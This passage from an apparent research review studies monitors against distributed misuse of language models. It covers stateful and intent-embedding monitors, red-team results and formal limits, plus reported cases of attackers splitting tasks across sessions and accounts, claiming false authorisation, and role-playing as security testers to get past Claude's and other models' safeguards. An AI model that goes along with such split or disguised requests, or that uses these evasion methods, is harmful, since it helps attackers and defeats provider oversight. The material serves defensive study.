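If the same service faced 100 distributed campaigns a day, the stateful monitor would catch about 66 and the standard monitor 55, at the test's detection rates. The provider would refuse about 67,000 harmless conversations for each campaign it caught. Human reviewers could not check that many alarms, so the provider would have to act on them automatically or ignore most of them.

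A provider could apply the monitor only to conversations about hacking. If those made up 1% of the total, false refusals would drop to about 44,000 a day. These would mainly affect people who work in computer security, and the false refusal rate for that group could be well above 1.47%. The Gemini probe's error rate was likewise much higher on harmless security questions than on ordinary prompts.

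Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in real traffic. That is about 29 times lower than the 1.47% reported by Brown and colleagues, but they count conversations rather than queries. A conversation of ten queries, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 0.5% chance of one, which reduces the difference to a factor of three. The subjects also differ. More importantly, Cunningham and colleagues compared their systems by refusal rates in the first week after deployment, while the 1.47% comes from a simulation.

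### Two months of attempts to beat the monitor

Brown and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of the stateful monitor for two months. The testers produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. The test was demanding because they could see each request's suspicion score and group, and could reset the monitor's memory, which real attackers could rarely do. The exercises were ones that GPT-5.2 could solve but the attackers' weaker models generally could not, so that a successful attack would give the attackers help they could not get from their own models.

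The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which the testers tried to mislead the second model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. The testers found weaknesses in how the monitor grouped requests and kept old evidence, and the researchers changed the final design to reduce them. Brown and colleagues still expect that a determined attacker could hide some evidence and complete part of a task.

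The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People who develop a jailbreak tend to try many versions of it, and they reuse parts of old versions even after switching accounts. A monitor that compares sessions can detect the similarity. In practice, this may be easier than detecting split tasks, the researchers' original aim, because attempts at the same jailbreak should resemble one another more than the parts of a split task do.

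### TwinGate: detection without account data

Brown and colleagues' monitor relies on an embedding model to group related requests, but two parts of one harmful project may share almost no vocabulary. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recognise that such parts belong together. The system is designed for a provider that knows nothing about who sent a request, so it uses only the text.

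TwinGate converts each request into two lists of numbers. A standard language encoder produces the first, s, which represents what the text literally means. A specially trained encoder produces the second, z, which represents the aim it might serve. TwinGate compares both with every earlier request j in its memory:

m_sem = max over j of (s · s_j), and m_int = max over j of (z · z_j).

The dot products measure similarity and reach 1 for identical lists. If m_sem exceeds a threshold, the new request is nearly a repeat of an old one, and TwinGate copies the old verdict. Otherwise, it blocks the request if m_int exceeds a second threshold. TwinGate therefore blocks a request that has a similar aim to an earlier one but different wording, even if it allowed the earlier one.

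Such a rule would block many ordinary users if harmless requests on related topics also had similar values of z. The training is designed to prevent this. For each harmful request i, it minimises

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ_p log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j / τ)].

P(i) is the set of other requests in the training batch that serve the same harmful aim as request i, and p runs over that set. In the denominator, j runs over every other request in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the formula distinguishes near requests from distant ones. Minimising L_i draws together the parts of one harmful task and pushes everything else away from them. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training never draws them together. When the researchers treated harmless requests the same way as harmful ones, performance collapsed.

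TwinGate's training and test data contained 3.62 million requests, including parts of 8,681 harmful aims and 250,625 harmless ones. The same three language models split both kinds of aim into parts, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a model's style. On aims absent from training, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful ones, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had almost 100 times as many false positives at the same recall.

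TwinGate cannot block the first request of an attack, because there is no earlier request to compare it with. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring three similar earlier requests instead of one would have delayed the first block to request 4.11 on average and lowered recall from 77% to 51%.

The false positive rate is much lower than that of Brown and colleagues, but the harmless traffic was easier to tell apart from attacks. Sun and colleagues took it from general collections of instructions and removed everything that a safety classifier flagged, which excluded many of the harmless requests most likely to resemble an attack, such as a security engineer's questions about malware. The rate is also per request, so at 0.2%, a service with 300 million requests a day would still wrongly block up to 600,000 of them.

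TwinGate is fast enough for a busy service. On four graphics processors it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, compared with around 200 for filters based on larger language models. Memory is a tighter limit, because one processor with 40 gigabytes could hold about 6 million requests, which would arrive in about an hour at that speed. Storing a day's history for the hypothetical service would take about 50 such processors for each of the two lists. Merging similar old entries reduced the requirement, and performance held up until the memory had room for less than a quarter of the traffic. Even so, tracking an attacker who spreads requests over weeks would take a lot of memory.

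An automated attacker that adapts its questions succeeded about 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. Rewording the requests raised the success rate against TwinGate to 16%, and full access to the trained encoder raised it to 18%. These results suggest that TwinGate doesn't depend on particular wording, but the attacks still had the kinds of aims that TwinGate had been trained on. Sun and colleagues, two of whom had also developed TwinGate, later retested adapted versions of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' monitor. Under strict limits on false blocks, neither stopped any attacks.

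### Monitors that have no strict setting

A provider with hundreds of millions of users needs a very low false positive rate, but some monitors can't reach one at any threshold. Pramod and colleagues found this in their benchmark of about 6,200 conversations, which covers split tasks and prompt injection, where a document or tool result contains hidden instructions for an agent. They set the false positive limit at 10% because it was the lowest common limit at which most of their monitors worked. At a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold when the open model Gemma 4 served as the monitor.

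This is because their monitors rate suspicion on a scale from 1 to 10. If a share φ of harmless conversations receives a 10, any threshold on that scale flags at least that share. An operator who needs a false positive rate below φ has to switch the monitor off. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, a threshold of 9 wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless conversations, while a threshold of 10 flagged none of them and caught 55% of the harmful tasks. The researchers tested that model on only a quarter of the data, which included about 130 harmless conversations, so its true false positive rate at a threshold of 10 could still be around 2%.

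All the benchmark's tests use single conversations, but in an appendix Pramod and colleagues discuss a task that a planner distributes among several agents. They point out that a monitor that reads each agent's transcript separately has the same limitation as one that reads each message separately. They consider the planner's transcript the natural one to monitor, because it contains every request. A company that runs the whole system can do this, but in the attack by Brown and colleagues, the planner ran on the attacker's side, so the provider could see only the agents' transcripts.

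### What triggers the second stage

Prediction 5 was that a second stage triggered only by per-request scores misses whatever the first stage misses, and that a trigger based on several requests would help. Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor has such a trigger and caught 65.8% of campaigns, compared with 55% for the standard monitor. This supports the prediction only indirectly. The standard monitor has no second stage, and the stateful monitor adds both the group trigger and a second model that reads across accounts, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

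In the red-team exercise, the stateful monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then stopped rising. Evidence from other sessions therefore seems to have helped in a way that seeing more of one conversation could not. But the monitor still missed a third of campaigns at its lower false positive rate, perhaps because some campaigns had parts that hardly looked suspicious. Random checks, the other remedy in prediction 5, remain untested.

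TwinGate can compare a request's aim with those of earlier requests even when no single request looks suspicious. However, its shortcut for repeated requests can prevent that comparison, much as ShieldFS did not run its system-wide classifier when its per-process classifiers were confident. The shortcut protects users who ask common questions from false alarms, but when an attacker needs the same help as many ordinary users, TwinGate tends to give the attacker the same verdict it gave them.

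## Formal limits when accounts cannot be linked

A monitor that compares requests from all users still misses many attacks, though a better design might catch some of them. Two groups of researchers have tried to work out the limit on how well any design could do. In their analyses, that limit depends less on the monitor than on what ordinary users ask for and whether the provider can recognise those users.

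### Harmful knowledge from acceptable answers

Most jailbreak tests check whether a model has produced a forbidden text. Someone who splits a task never needs such a text, so Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much the answers add to what the attacker knows. Take a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge. Let p be the probability that the attacker's own model gives to the correct option before it questions the guarded model, and q the probability afterwards. The leakage is

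q × log(q / p).

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and one from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but only the first gives the attacker a usable answer. Because the formula multiplies by q, the leakage is about 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second, using natural logarithms.

The researchers tried this on biology and chemistry questions flagged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, which also filtered the guarded model's inputs and outputs. When a small Mistral model planned the questions, splitting leaked 0.95 on average in biology, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method, and set off the filter about a third as often. In chemistry, the difference for that model could have been due to chance. With a small Llama model as the planner, less leaked overall, but splitting clearly beat the jailbreak in both subjects.

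A provider that wanted a guarantee would have to limit what each answer leaks. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if no single answer leaks more than ε on average, k answers given in separate conversations leak at most k × ε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. That term is zero in the simplest case. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the provider has to reduce ε as the number of questions grows.

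One filter that meets such a limit returns the model's real answer with probability

t = min(1, ε / L),

where L is the most that any single answer could leak, and otherwise returns nothing. Ordinary users whose questions pass through this filter get t times the usefulness they would have had without it. If L is 1 and the provider wants ten questions to leak no more than 0.5 in total, ε is 0.05 and the filter answers one question in twenty.

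Random silence is a crude defence, but Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit for every filter that offers the same guarantee. An ordinary user can learn at most ε plus an allowance from an answer. The allowance is larger when the user's subject is further from the forbidden one, and when the answer mostly supports conclusions that the provider considers harmless. A chemistry student whose question overlaps heavily with a weapons question may therefore learn little more than the attacker does.

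These are worst-case results. No provider could calculate L, because it covers every possible question and everything an attacker might already know. The guarantee for several answers also assumes a filter that does not use earlier conversations, so a provider that used them might do better.

### The same traffic in two worlds

In their work on unlinkable accounts, Sun and colleagues model the provider as an ideal defender that lacks only knowledge of who combines the answers. This defender has a record of every request sent to the service, knows exactly which accounts the service can link, and has unlimited computing power. It can also look up which step of which harmful task a request would supply. Any limit on this defender applies to every real monitor that works from the same traffic, because the ideal defender could copy the real monitor's decisions.

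Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, and requests for them arrive through three accounts that the service cannot link. In one case, one person owns all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers, each of whom needs one answer for legitimate work. The requests, accounts and order of arrival are the same in both cases.

The first request is the same in both worlds, so any policy based on the traffic makes the same decision in both. When the next request arrives, the history is also the same, so the policy again makes the same decision, and this repeats for every later request. Randomizing the decisions makes no difference, because the same random draws lead to the same decisions. The policy therefore cannot distinguish one person with three accounts from three strangers who do nothing wrong, and if it allows all three requests, the person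 with three accounts completes a harmful task.

De Gaspari and colleagues made a similar argument about processes that match ordinary software, but there the defender could watch the victim's files instead.

The two-worlds argument is narrower than it may sound. A policy that blocks all three requests stops the attack, but it also blocks the strangers. The provider may also know that three strangers rarely make these particular requests on the same day, in which case blocking would usually be right. Sun and colleagues accept that accounts, timing and wording can provide statistical evidence of a connection. The practical measure of a policy is how many ordinary users it has to block to stop one attacker.

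### The price of stopping an attack

Sun and colleagues calculate that price for an attacker who requests each step once. They assume that, as far as the service can tell, any of the requests for a given step is equally likely to be the attacker's. The lowest attack success rate (ASR) that the ideal defender can guarantee for every task is then

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of matched benign requests that the defender blocks. Each task has a step that the fewest ordinary users ask for. D is the number of requests those users make for that step, added up over all the tasks.

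For example, a task might need two steps, with ordinary users making 10 requests for one and 40 for the other. The attacker's request for the rarer step is one of 11 that look alike, so to be sure of blocking it, a defender must also block the 10 benign ones. Blocking it half the time means blocking five benign requests on average. The same protection at the more common step would mean blocking 20, so the defender should concentrate on the rarer one, and the task adds 10 to D. Across all tasks, stopping each with probability r means blocking r × D benign requests on average. If the defender is willing to block at most B benign requests, r is at most B/D.

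A defender can reach this limit by making one random draw for the whole attack campaign. With probability B/D, the defender blocks every request for the rarest step of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. No policy can do better under the same assumptions, although no company would run a service this way.

Sun and colleagues' data contain 91 tasks with 365 steps and 11,393 matched benign requests, and D is 1,998. The formula gives these results:

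| Matched benign requests blocked | Share of all matched benign requests | Lowest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 1% | 94% |
| 500 | 4.4% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 50% |
| 1,998 | 17.54% | 0% |

The share of benign requests that the defender must block doesn't depend on how busy the service is. If every step became ten times as popular, the defender would have to block ten times as many benign requests, but the same share of them. That share depends on how evenly ordinary users spread their requests over the steps. When each of the 365 steps had exactly one matched benign request, full protection required blocking 24.93% of those requests, because no task had a rarer step that the defender could block instead. If only the attacker needed some step, a provider that recognised it could stop the task without blocking any benign requests.

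A provider could also stop some tasks completely and ignore the rest. Stopping the quarter of tasks that require blocking the fewest benign requests would block 2.23% of matched benign requests, about half as many as reducing success on every task to 75%. But an attacker would succeed every time with the other three-quarters of the tasks.

### When the provider recognises its ordinary users

All of these results assume that ordinary users look as new to the service as the attacker does, but many ordinary users come back. Sun and colleagues therefore examined the opposite extreme, in which all the ordinary requests for a step come from one stable group that the service recognises, and the attacker is a newcomer. The defender can then block newcomers and let that group through.

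This stops every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.80% of matched benign requests, the equivalent of one wrongful block per task. The requests and tasks are the same as before, so the share blocked falls from 17.54% only because the provider recognises its ordinary users.

Most services would lie between these extremes. The researchers generated 800 random ways of assigning the benign requests to groups of accounts and allowed the defender to block 1% of the requests. When the defender blocked newcomers, the median attack success rate was 80%, so a typical arrangement was much closer to the unfavourable extreme. The middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%.

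Repeated attempts remove most of the advantage. A blocked attacker can try again, and the provider never finds out whether it blocked an attacker or an honest newcomer. In the favourable case, with the same 1% limit, attack success rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and to 92% with sixteen.

Part of this collapse comes from how Sun and colleagues count the harm to ordinary users. They assume that a wrongly blocked user also tries again, and they count each further block as additional harm. If a provider counted only the users who never got an answer, the formula would give the same trade-off for any number of attempts, as long as the policy kept blocking. Ordinary users would probably count the repeated blocks too, since being refused repeatedly is worse than being refused once.

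### Ten policies on 91 tasks

A real monitor has to infer what a request would supply, which the ideal defender already knows. To see how much this matters, Sun and colleagues compared ten policies: no defence, eight monitors that a provider could build, and one that was given the exact step each request supplied.

The 91 tasks came from a set of 491 synthetic programming tasks. The researchers could split 262 of these successfully, and kept the 91 that had at least ten matched benign requests for every step. Language models wrote the benign requests, giving each an innocent context. A request counted as matched only if the service's answer to it passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The researchers then rotated which request served as the attacker's, so that no policy could succeed by recognising the attacker's wording.

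They tuned the policies on some of the tasks, then tested them on 21 held-out tasks of a similar kind and on 23 more from 11 families not used in tuning. A usable policy could wrongly block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, which consisted mainly of real ChatGPT queries. The table gives the results for attackers who tried each step once. Its last row is a reference policy, not one of the ten, that is given information about who pools the answers.

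| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched benign requests blocked | Attack success, unseen families | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety classifier on the current request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping by Brown and colleagues, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
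| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Language model given descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Language model given neutral records of past requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Comparison with a list of known steps | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.56% |
| Exact knowledge of every step | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Knowledge of who pools the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

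On the unseen families, every policy that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed. In a further test with many matched benign requests, a second attempt raised the success rate to 100%. The monitors that reduced attack success did so by blocking 4.6% to 65% of the matched benign requests.

Badly chosen thresholds explain only part of the failure. Sun and colleagues later chose the best thresholds using the unseen families themselves, which no provider could do in advance. Even with the best of the monitors they could retune, 96.3% of attacks still succeeded within the 1% limit. Stopping every attack required blocking 65% of matched benign requests.

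Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for steps of the harmful tasks from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. The monitors were much worse at distinguishing attackers from benign users who made the same request. Across almost 1,400 thresholds, the median policy blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones.

That ratio confirms that the test worked as its designers intended, but it is not evidence that real attackers' requests look like everyone else's. The same request came from the attacker in some runs and from an ordinary user in others, so a policy that judged requests by their content had almost no way to block one more often than the other.

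The last two rows of the table cover a policy with exact knowledge of the steps and one given information about who pooled the answers. The first stopped every attack, but only by treating the whole service as one suspect and blocking more than a fifth of matched benign requests. This is more than the formula requires, because the policy had to decide as requests arrived and could not plan around the rarest steps. When it had to keep a separate record for each group of linked accounts, it stopped no attacks, though it also blocked nobody. The second policy blocked only the request that would have completed a harmful task, so it stopped every attack without a wrongful block. No provider has that information, and without it even a policy that understood the requests perfectly could not stop the attacks without blocking benign requests.

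### How much depends on the assumptions

The 99% figure covers fewer than a fifth of the original 491 tasks, those with working parts and enough matched benign requests for every part. All were synthetic programming tasks, and the number of benign requests matched to each part reflects how many acceptable ones the language models wrote, not how many programmers need that part. The 17.54% is therefore a worked example rather than an estimate for any real service. Real harmful tasks may also share steps, which helps the defender because blocking one step can then stop several tasks. When the researchers merged steps until 80% of them were shared, the figure for full protection fell to 13.41%.

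How often legitimate users ask for the same steps matters more. With only one matched benign request for each attack request, the policy that kept a running summary held attack success on the unseen families to about 40% within both limits. With between 11 and 12 matched benign requests for each attack request, no usable policy got attack success below 99%. Requests for common software components are probably closer to the second case. A dangerous laboratory procedure that very few people have a legitimate reason to ask about would be closer to the first, and a provider could block it for everyone while refusing few legitimate requests.

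*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of misuse, in which people copy a model's abilities by sending it many queries through accounts that the provider cannot link. A monitor can detect such a campaign only when its accounts look more coordinated than any group of ordinary users. In the paper's tests, the campaigns that the monitor could not detect had lost most of their value for the attacker. But no version of the monitor was usable when colluding accounts were as rare as they would be on a real service. A provider would need its own logs to measure how much its ordinary users resemble a coordinated group.

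Sun and colleagues also assume that an attacker can always obtain new identities that the service cannot link. This may be too pessimistic. In experiments in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), language models link pseudonymous accounts of the same person across platforms or periods of time. But an online profile usually reveals more about its owner than a single request for code. Identity checks could weaken the assumption more directly.

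The 1% limit on blocking matched benign requests is a choice too. Let m be the share of harmless traffic that consists of matched benign requests. The overall rate of wrongful blocking is then

m × (matched benign requests blocked) + (1 − m) × (unrelated requests blocked).

In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, m was only 0.061%, so the policy with exact knowledge of the steps would wrongly block about 0.016% of all harmless requests, even though it blocked a quarter of the matched ones. That is less than the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged in real traffic. The comparison with known steps could have stopped every one-attempt attack while wrongly blocking only 0.093% of harmless requests.

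Sun and colleagues warn that this way of counting understates the defence's burden on users, and they are right that the same few users would bear nearly all of it. But a provider might accept that burden for a short list of very dangerous tasks. It would be harder to accept for hacking in general, where the list would be long and the people affected would include many computer security professionals.

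### Why Brown and colleagues found more success

Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor caught 65.8% of distributed attacks in its original tests while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations, but the same design stopped no attacks in Sun and colleagues' version.

The retest was weak. Sun and colleagues had planned to use a much larger language model as the judge, but because of the cost they used only one with about two billion parameters. The judge read only the first 400 characters of each request. By an oversight, all the matched benign requests opened with the same background text, so for nearly all of them the excerpt ended before the actual request began. The researchers found this problem and confirmed that the scores could not separate attackers from ordinary users once the text was deleted, but they gave no new attack success rates for the monitors that used this judge. Tuning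 had also set the adapted monitor's threshold so high that it blocked nothing.

The retest of TwinGate is more convincing because the researchers repaired the adapted version, which at first read only 64 tokens of requests that typically ran to well over a thousand. Reading a longer excerpt made it better at recognising what a request would supply, but it still had no usable threshold because almost every request, harmful or not, closely resembled an earlier one. In the original TwinGate tests, Sun and colleagues used harmless requests that differed much more from the attacks.

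Brown and colleagues' tests were also easier for the defender for reasons unrelated to the judge. The harmless traffic came from ordinary coding and web tasks and included no matched benign requests. Brown and colleagues treated hacking-competition exercises as forbidden to have something realistic to detect, but said that real services need not refuse them. Many people on a real service work on such exercises legitimately, and the monitor would have to leave these matched benign users alone.

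The standards for success also differed. The lowest rate of wrongful refusals, 1.47% of conversations, is about three times the 0.5% that Sun and colleagues allow for unrelated requests. Brown and colleagues also counted a campaign as caught after one refusal, although the attacker might still have finished the task by trying again.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Brown and colleagues write that their monitor helps when the parts of an attack leave enough repeated, related evidence, but that it does not solve distributed misuse. Sun and colleagues chose tasks whose parts leave only evidence that ordinary requests also leave. Real attacks probably include both kinds of parts, but nobody has measured the proportions.

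### What this means for predictions 2 and 4

Prediction 2 was that improving a per-request classifier recovers little, and nothing when ordinary users make the same requests. The theory supports this because even a perfect classifier would only tell the defender exactly what each request supplies, and a defender who knew that would still face the full loss in the formula. The experiments are weaker evidence because rotating the requests built the key assumption into the test. Prediction 2 is therefore secure for harmful tasks whose parts many ordinary users also need, but it is still unclear how many harmful tasks are like that.

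The evidence is stronger for prediction 4, that recovery depends on linkage when the parts arrive through several accounts. With exact knowledge of the steps, the same kind of record-keeping stopped no attacks when it tracked accounts and every attack when it tracked the people who received the answers. Isak and Dressman assume that an attacker keeps to one user ID, so Magnet's 75% recall applies only where the provider has linkage. Grouping requests by resemblance should give results between those for no linkage and full linkage, and should work less well as more people ask for similar help. Brown and colleagues' results fit the first expectation, and the tests with different numbers of matched benign requests fit the second.

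But prediction 4 considered only links between the attacker's accounts. A provider that cannot link any of them can still gain a lot by recognising its regular users, as the fall in cost from 17.54% to 0.80% shows. How long that gain lasts depends on how many times a newcomer can try again.

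## Cases reported by AI companies and security researchers

In the experiments, researchers designed the attackers to split their tasks. Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from AI companies, which publish accounts of users they have banned, and from security researchers who have found attackers' chat logs. A filter's recall can't be calculated from either source, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

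### An espionage campaign against about thirty targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored was using Claude Code, a programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and the attackers extracted data in some of them.

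The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the attack and combined the results across sessions. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and the human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Unlike the guarded model in Brown and colleagues' experiments, Claude also did some of the planning, so Anthropic's records contained part of the plan.

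Besides splitting the task, the operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to winning Claude's cooperation, so the case can't show how well splitting would have worked on its own.

The attack went on long enough to trigger detection. At its peak, it sent several requests a second, a rate no human operator could have sustained. Ransomware divided evenly among thousands of processes was conspicuous for much the same reason. Breaking into 30 networks requires heavy use of the model, but someone who needs only four answers would not produce such a visible pattern of activity.

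Anthropic's investigators spent ten days mapping the campaign, with Claude's help, and banned accounts as they identified them. Anthropic does not report how many accounts there were. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

### Work split across sessions

In the clearest single-account case in Anthropic's 2026 report, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier lists. The goods had both civilian and military uses, and the likely customers were Russian government bodies and defence companies. Anthropic says each request seemed mundane, which makes this kind of misuse particularly hard to identify.

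But the same user had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described how the purchases would get around European trade controls. A monitor that read the whole account would have found the plan in the user's own words, which is consistent with prediction 3. Anthropic banned the account but does not explain what first drew attention to it, or how much equipment reached military customers.

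OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes similar disclosures in an influence operation that used a cluster of accounts. The operators asked ChatGPT for routine help formatting data and managing social media accounts, and had it polish internal work reports that revealed their precautions. People who use a model for all their office work seem to give it their internal paperwork too, but someone who used it only for the parts of one harmful task would have less reason to.

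A weapons-engineering group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members concealed what the software was for and spread the work over several sessions so that no single session revealed the full aim. Anthropic mentions more than one account but describes the work as split between sessions. Its safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, because within hours members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development and banned its accounts. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that it could keep using without Claude.

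Anthropic compares split requests with unsplit ones in one other case. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user developing surveillance malware. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development requests and continued it in later, smaller sessions. This agrees with prediction 1, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the drop in refusals is unknown. The user built and tested tools with Claude but did not run live attacks with it. The user also had free accounts under 16 one-person organisations, so this is partly a multi-account case.

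### What attackers' own logs contain

AI providers can only report misuse they notice. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco Talos, the technology company Cisco's threat research group, partly avoids this problem by using prompt logs collected from attackers' machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). The sample therefore doesn't depend on a provider having caught anyone, although it favours careless attackers.

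Cisco Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way past the models' safeguards. Mascellino (2026) put this finding in the headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, but the original Talos report gives at least as much weight to simpler methods. Many users simply claimed to own the systems they were attacking, or to be taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Most of the time, a claim of permission was enough. Cisco Talos gives no counts, so it is unclear how often anyone needed to split a task.

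False claims and split tasks require different defences. When a user lies about having permission, the conversation still contains the attack, and the provider can ask for proof. In some of the logs, the model refused to test a company's systems without a written agreement or a link to a bounty programme. In others, it accepted a short assurance that the user owned the site. Asking for proof would do little to stop a well-split task, because no single request would seem to need permission.

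The best example of splitting in the logs is Hephaestus, a toolkit that breaks into networks without human help. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. They compromised a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any model objected. The operators also worded their instructions to sound harmless, so the lack of objections can't be attributed to splitting alone. Cisco Talos adds that authorised security testers use the same kind of tool, which makes it harder for providers to block.

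When models did refuse, it was often too late. One unskilled user got help building a tool that floods websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model began to object as evidence grew that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but the basic tool already worked. Another user was refused and switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise describes attackers who use different models at different points in an operation.

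### Work spread over many accounts

Two cases from OpenAI most closely resemble the experiments with many accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who used each account for one session and made small improvements every time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking operator who managed several ChatGPT accounts. The model refused direct requests for malicious content, so the operator asked mostly for building blocks. OpenAI tied the accounts to criminal groups partly because their users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel, which a monitor that read only requests would not have seen.

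In other cases the attacker used many accounts but did not split a task. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false political news, including at least 300 invented stories. Rotating accounts helped the operator avoid usage limits and detection, but each batch of requests was for fabricated news, so a better per-request filter could in principle have stopped it. Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms, but no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

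A network of more than 20 dating apps was harder to recognise from its requests. A company based in China used Claude to play the people customers thought they were meeting. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake personas talked with at least 25,000 real people, who paid to continue the conversations. Anthropic reports that the deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app. The harm came from telling customers, outside those exchanges, that the service was fully human. Requests from honest role-play apps would be close to matched benign requests for comparison. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic often catches such accounts through signs of account abuse, whatever the conversations contain.

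An account can also contain requests from more than one person. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude, to attack 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations. The activist gained access to at least 14 of them and stole data including records of party members and donors. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners, so a monitor that assessed each account as a whole would have assessed the victim and the attacker together.

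Resellers cause the same confusion on a larger scale. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of them with Claude in a few days.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest reported campaigns with many accounts are illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. A single answer does no noticeable harm, and the value comes from pooling millions of them. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of this and gives figures for five.

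| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

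Anthropic attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence, but it competes with them, and outsiders can't examine the traffic. It also reports that Alibaba used the answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, its accounts would have averaged about 850 each. Xiaomi's would have averaged about 13 a day, which would not stand out for an ordinary user. A limit on each account's use might have caught Alibaba's campaign but not Xiaomi's.

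Anthropic looks for irregular activity and for account data that point to a reselling network, and it has trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It then tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts so that it can act against all of them together. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used in Alibaba's campaign, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

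Linking the accounts did not always identify who would use the answers. Some accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers, while SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts from data vendors. The people who wrote those requests had their own purposes, so the wording would not have revealed that someone else was collecting the answers. Anthropic's best chance in such cases is to recognise the intermediary.

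Google (2026) also reports frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities, and says it disabled the accounts involved. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* mentions one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts, far fewer than in most of Anthropic's cases. All these extraction campaigns, like the espionage campaign, needed far more answers than a small harmful task would, which made them easier to notice.

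### How investigators search past traffic

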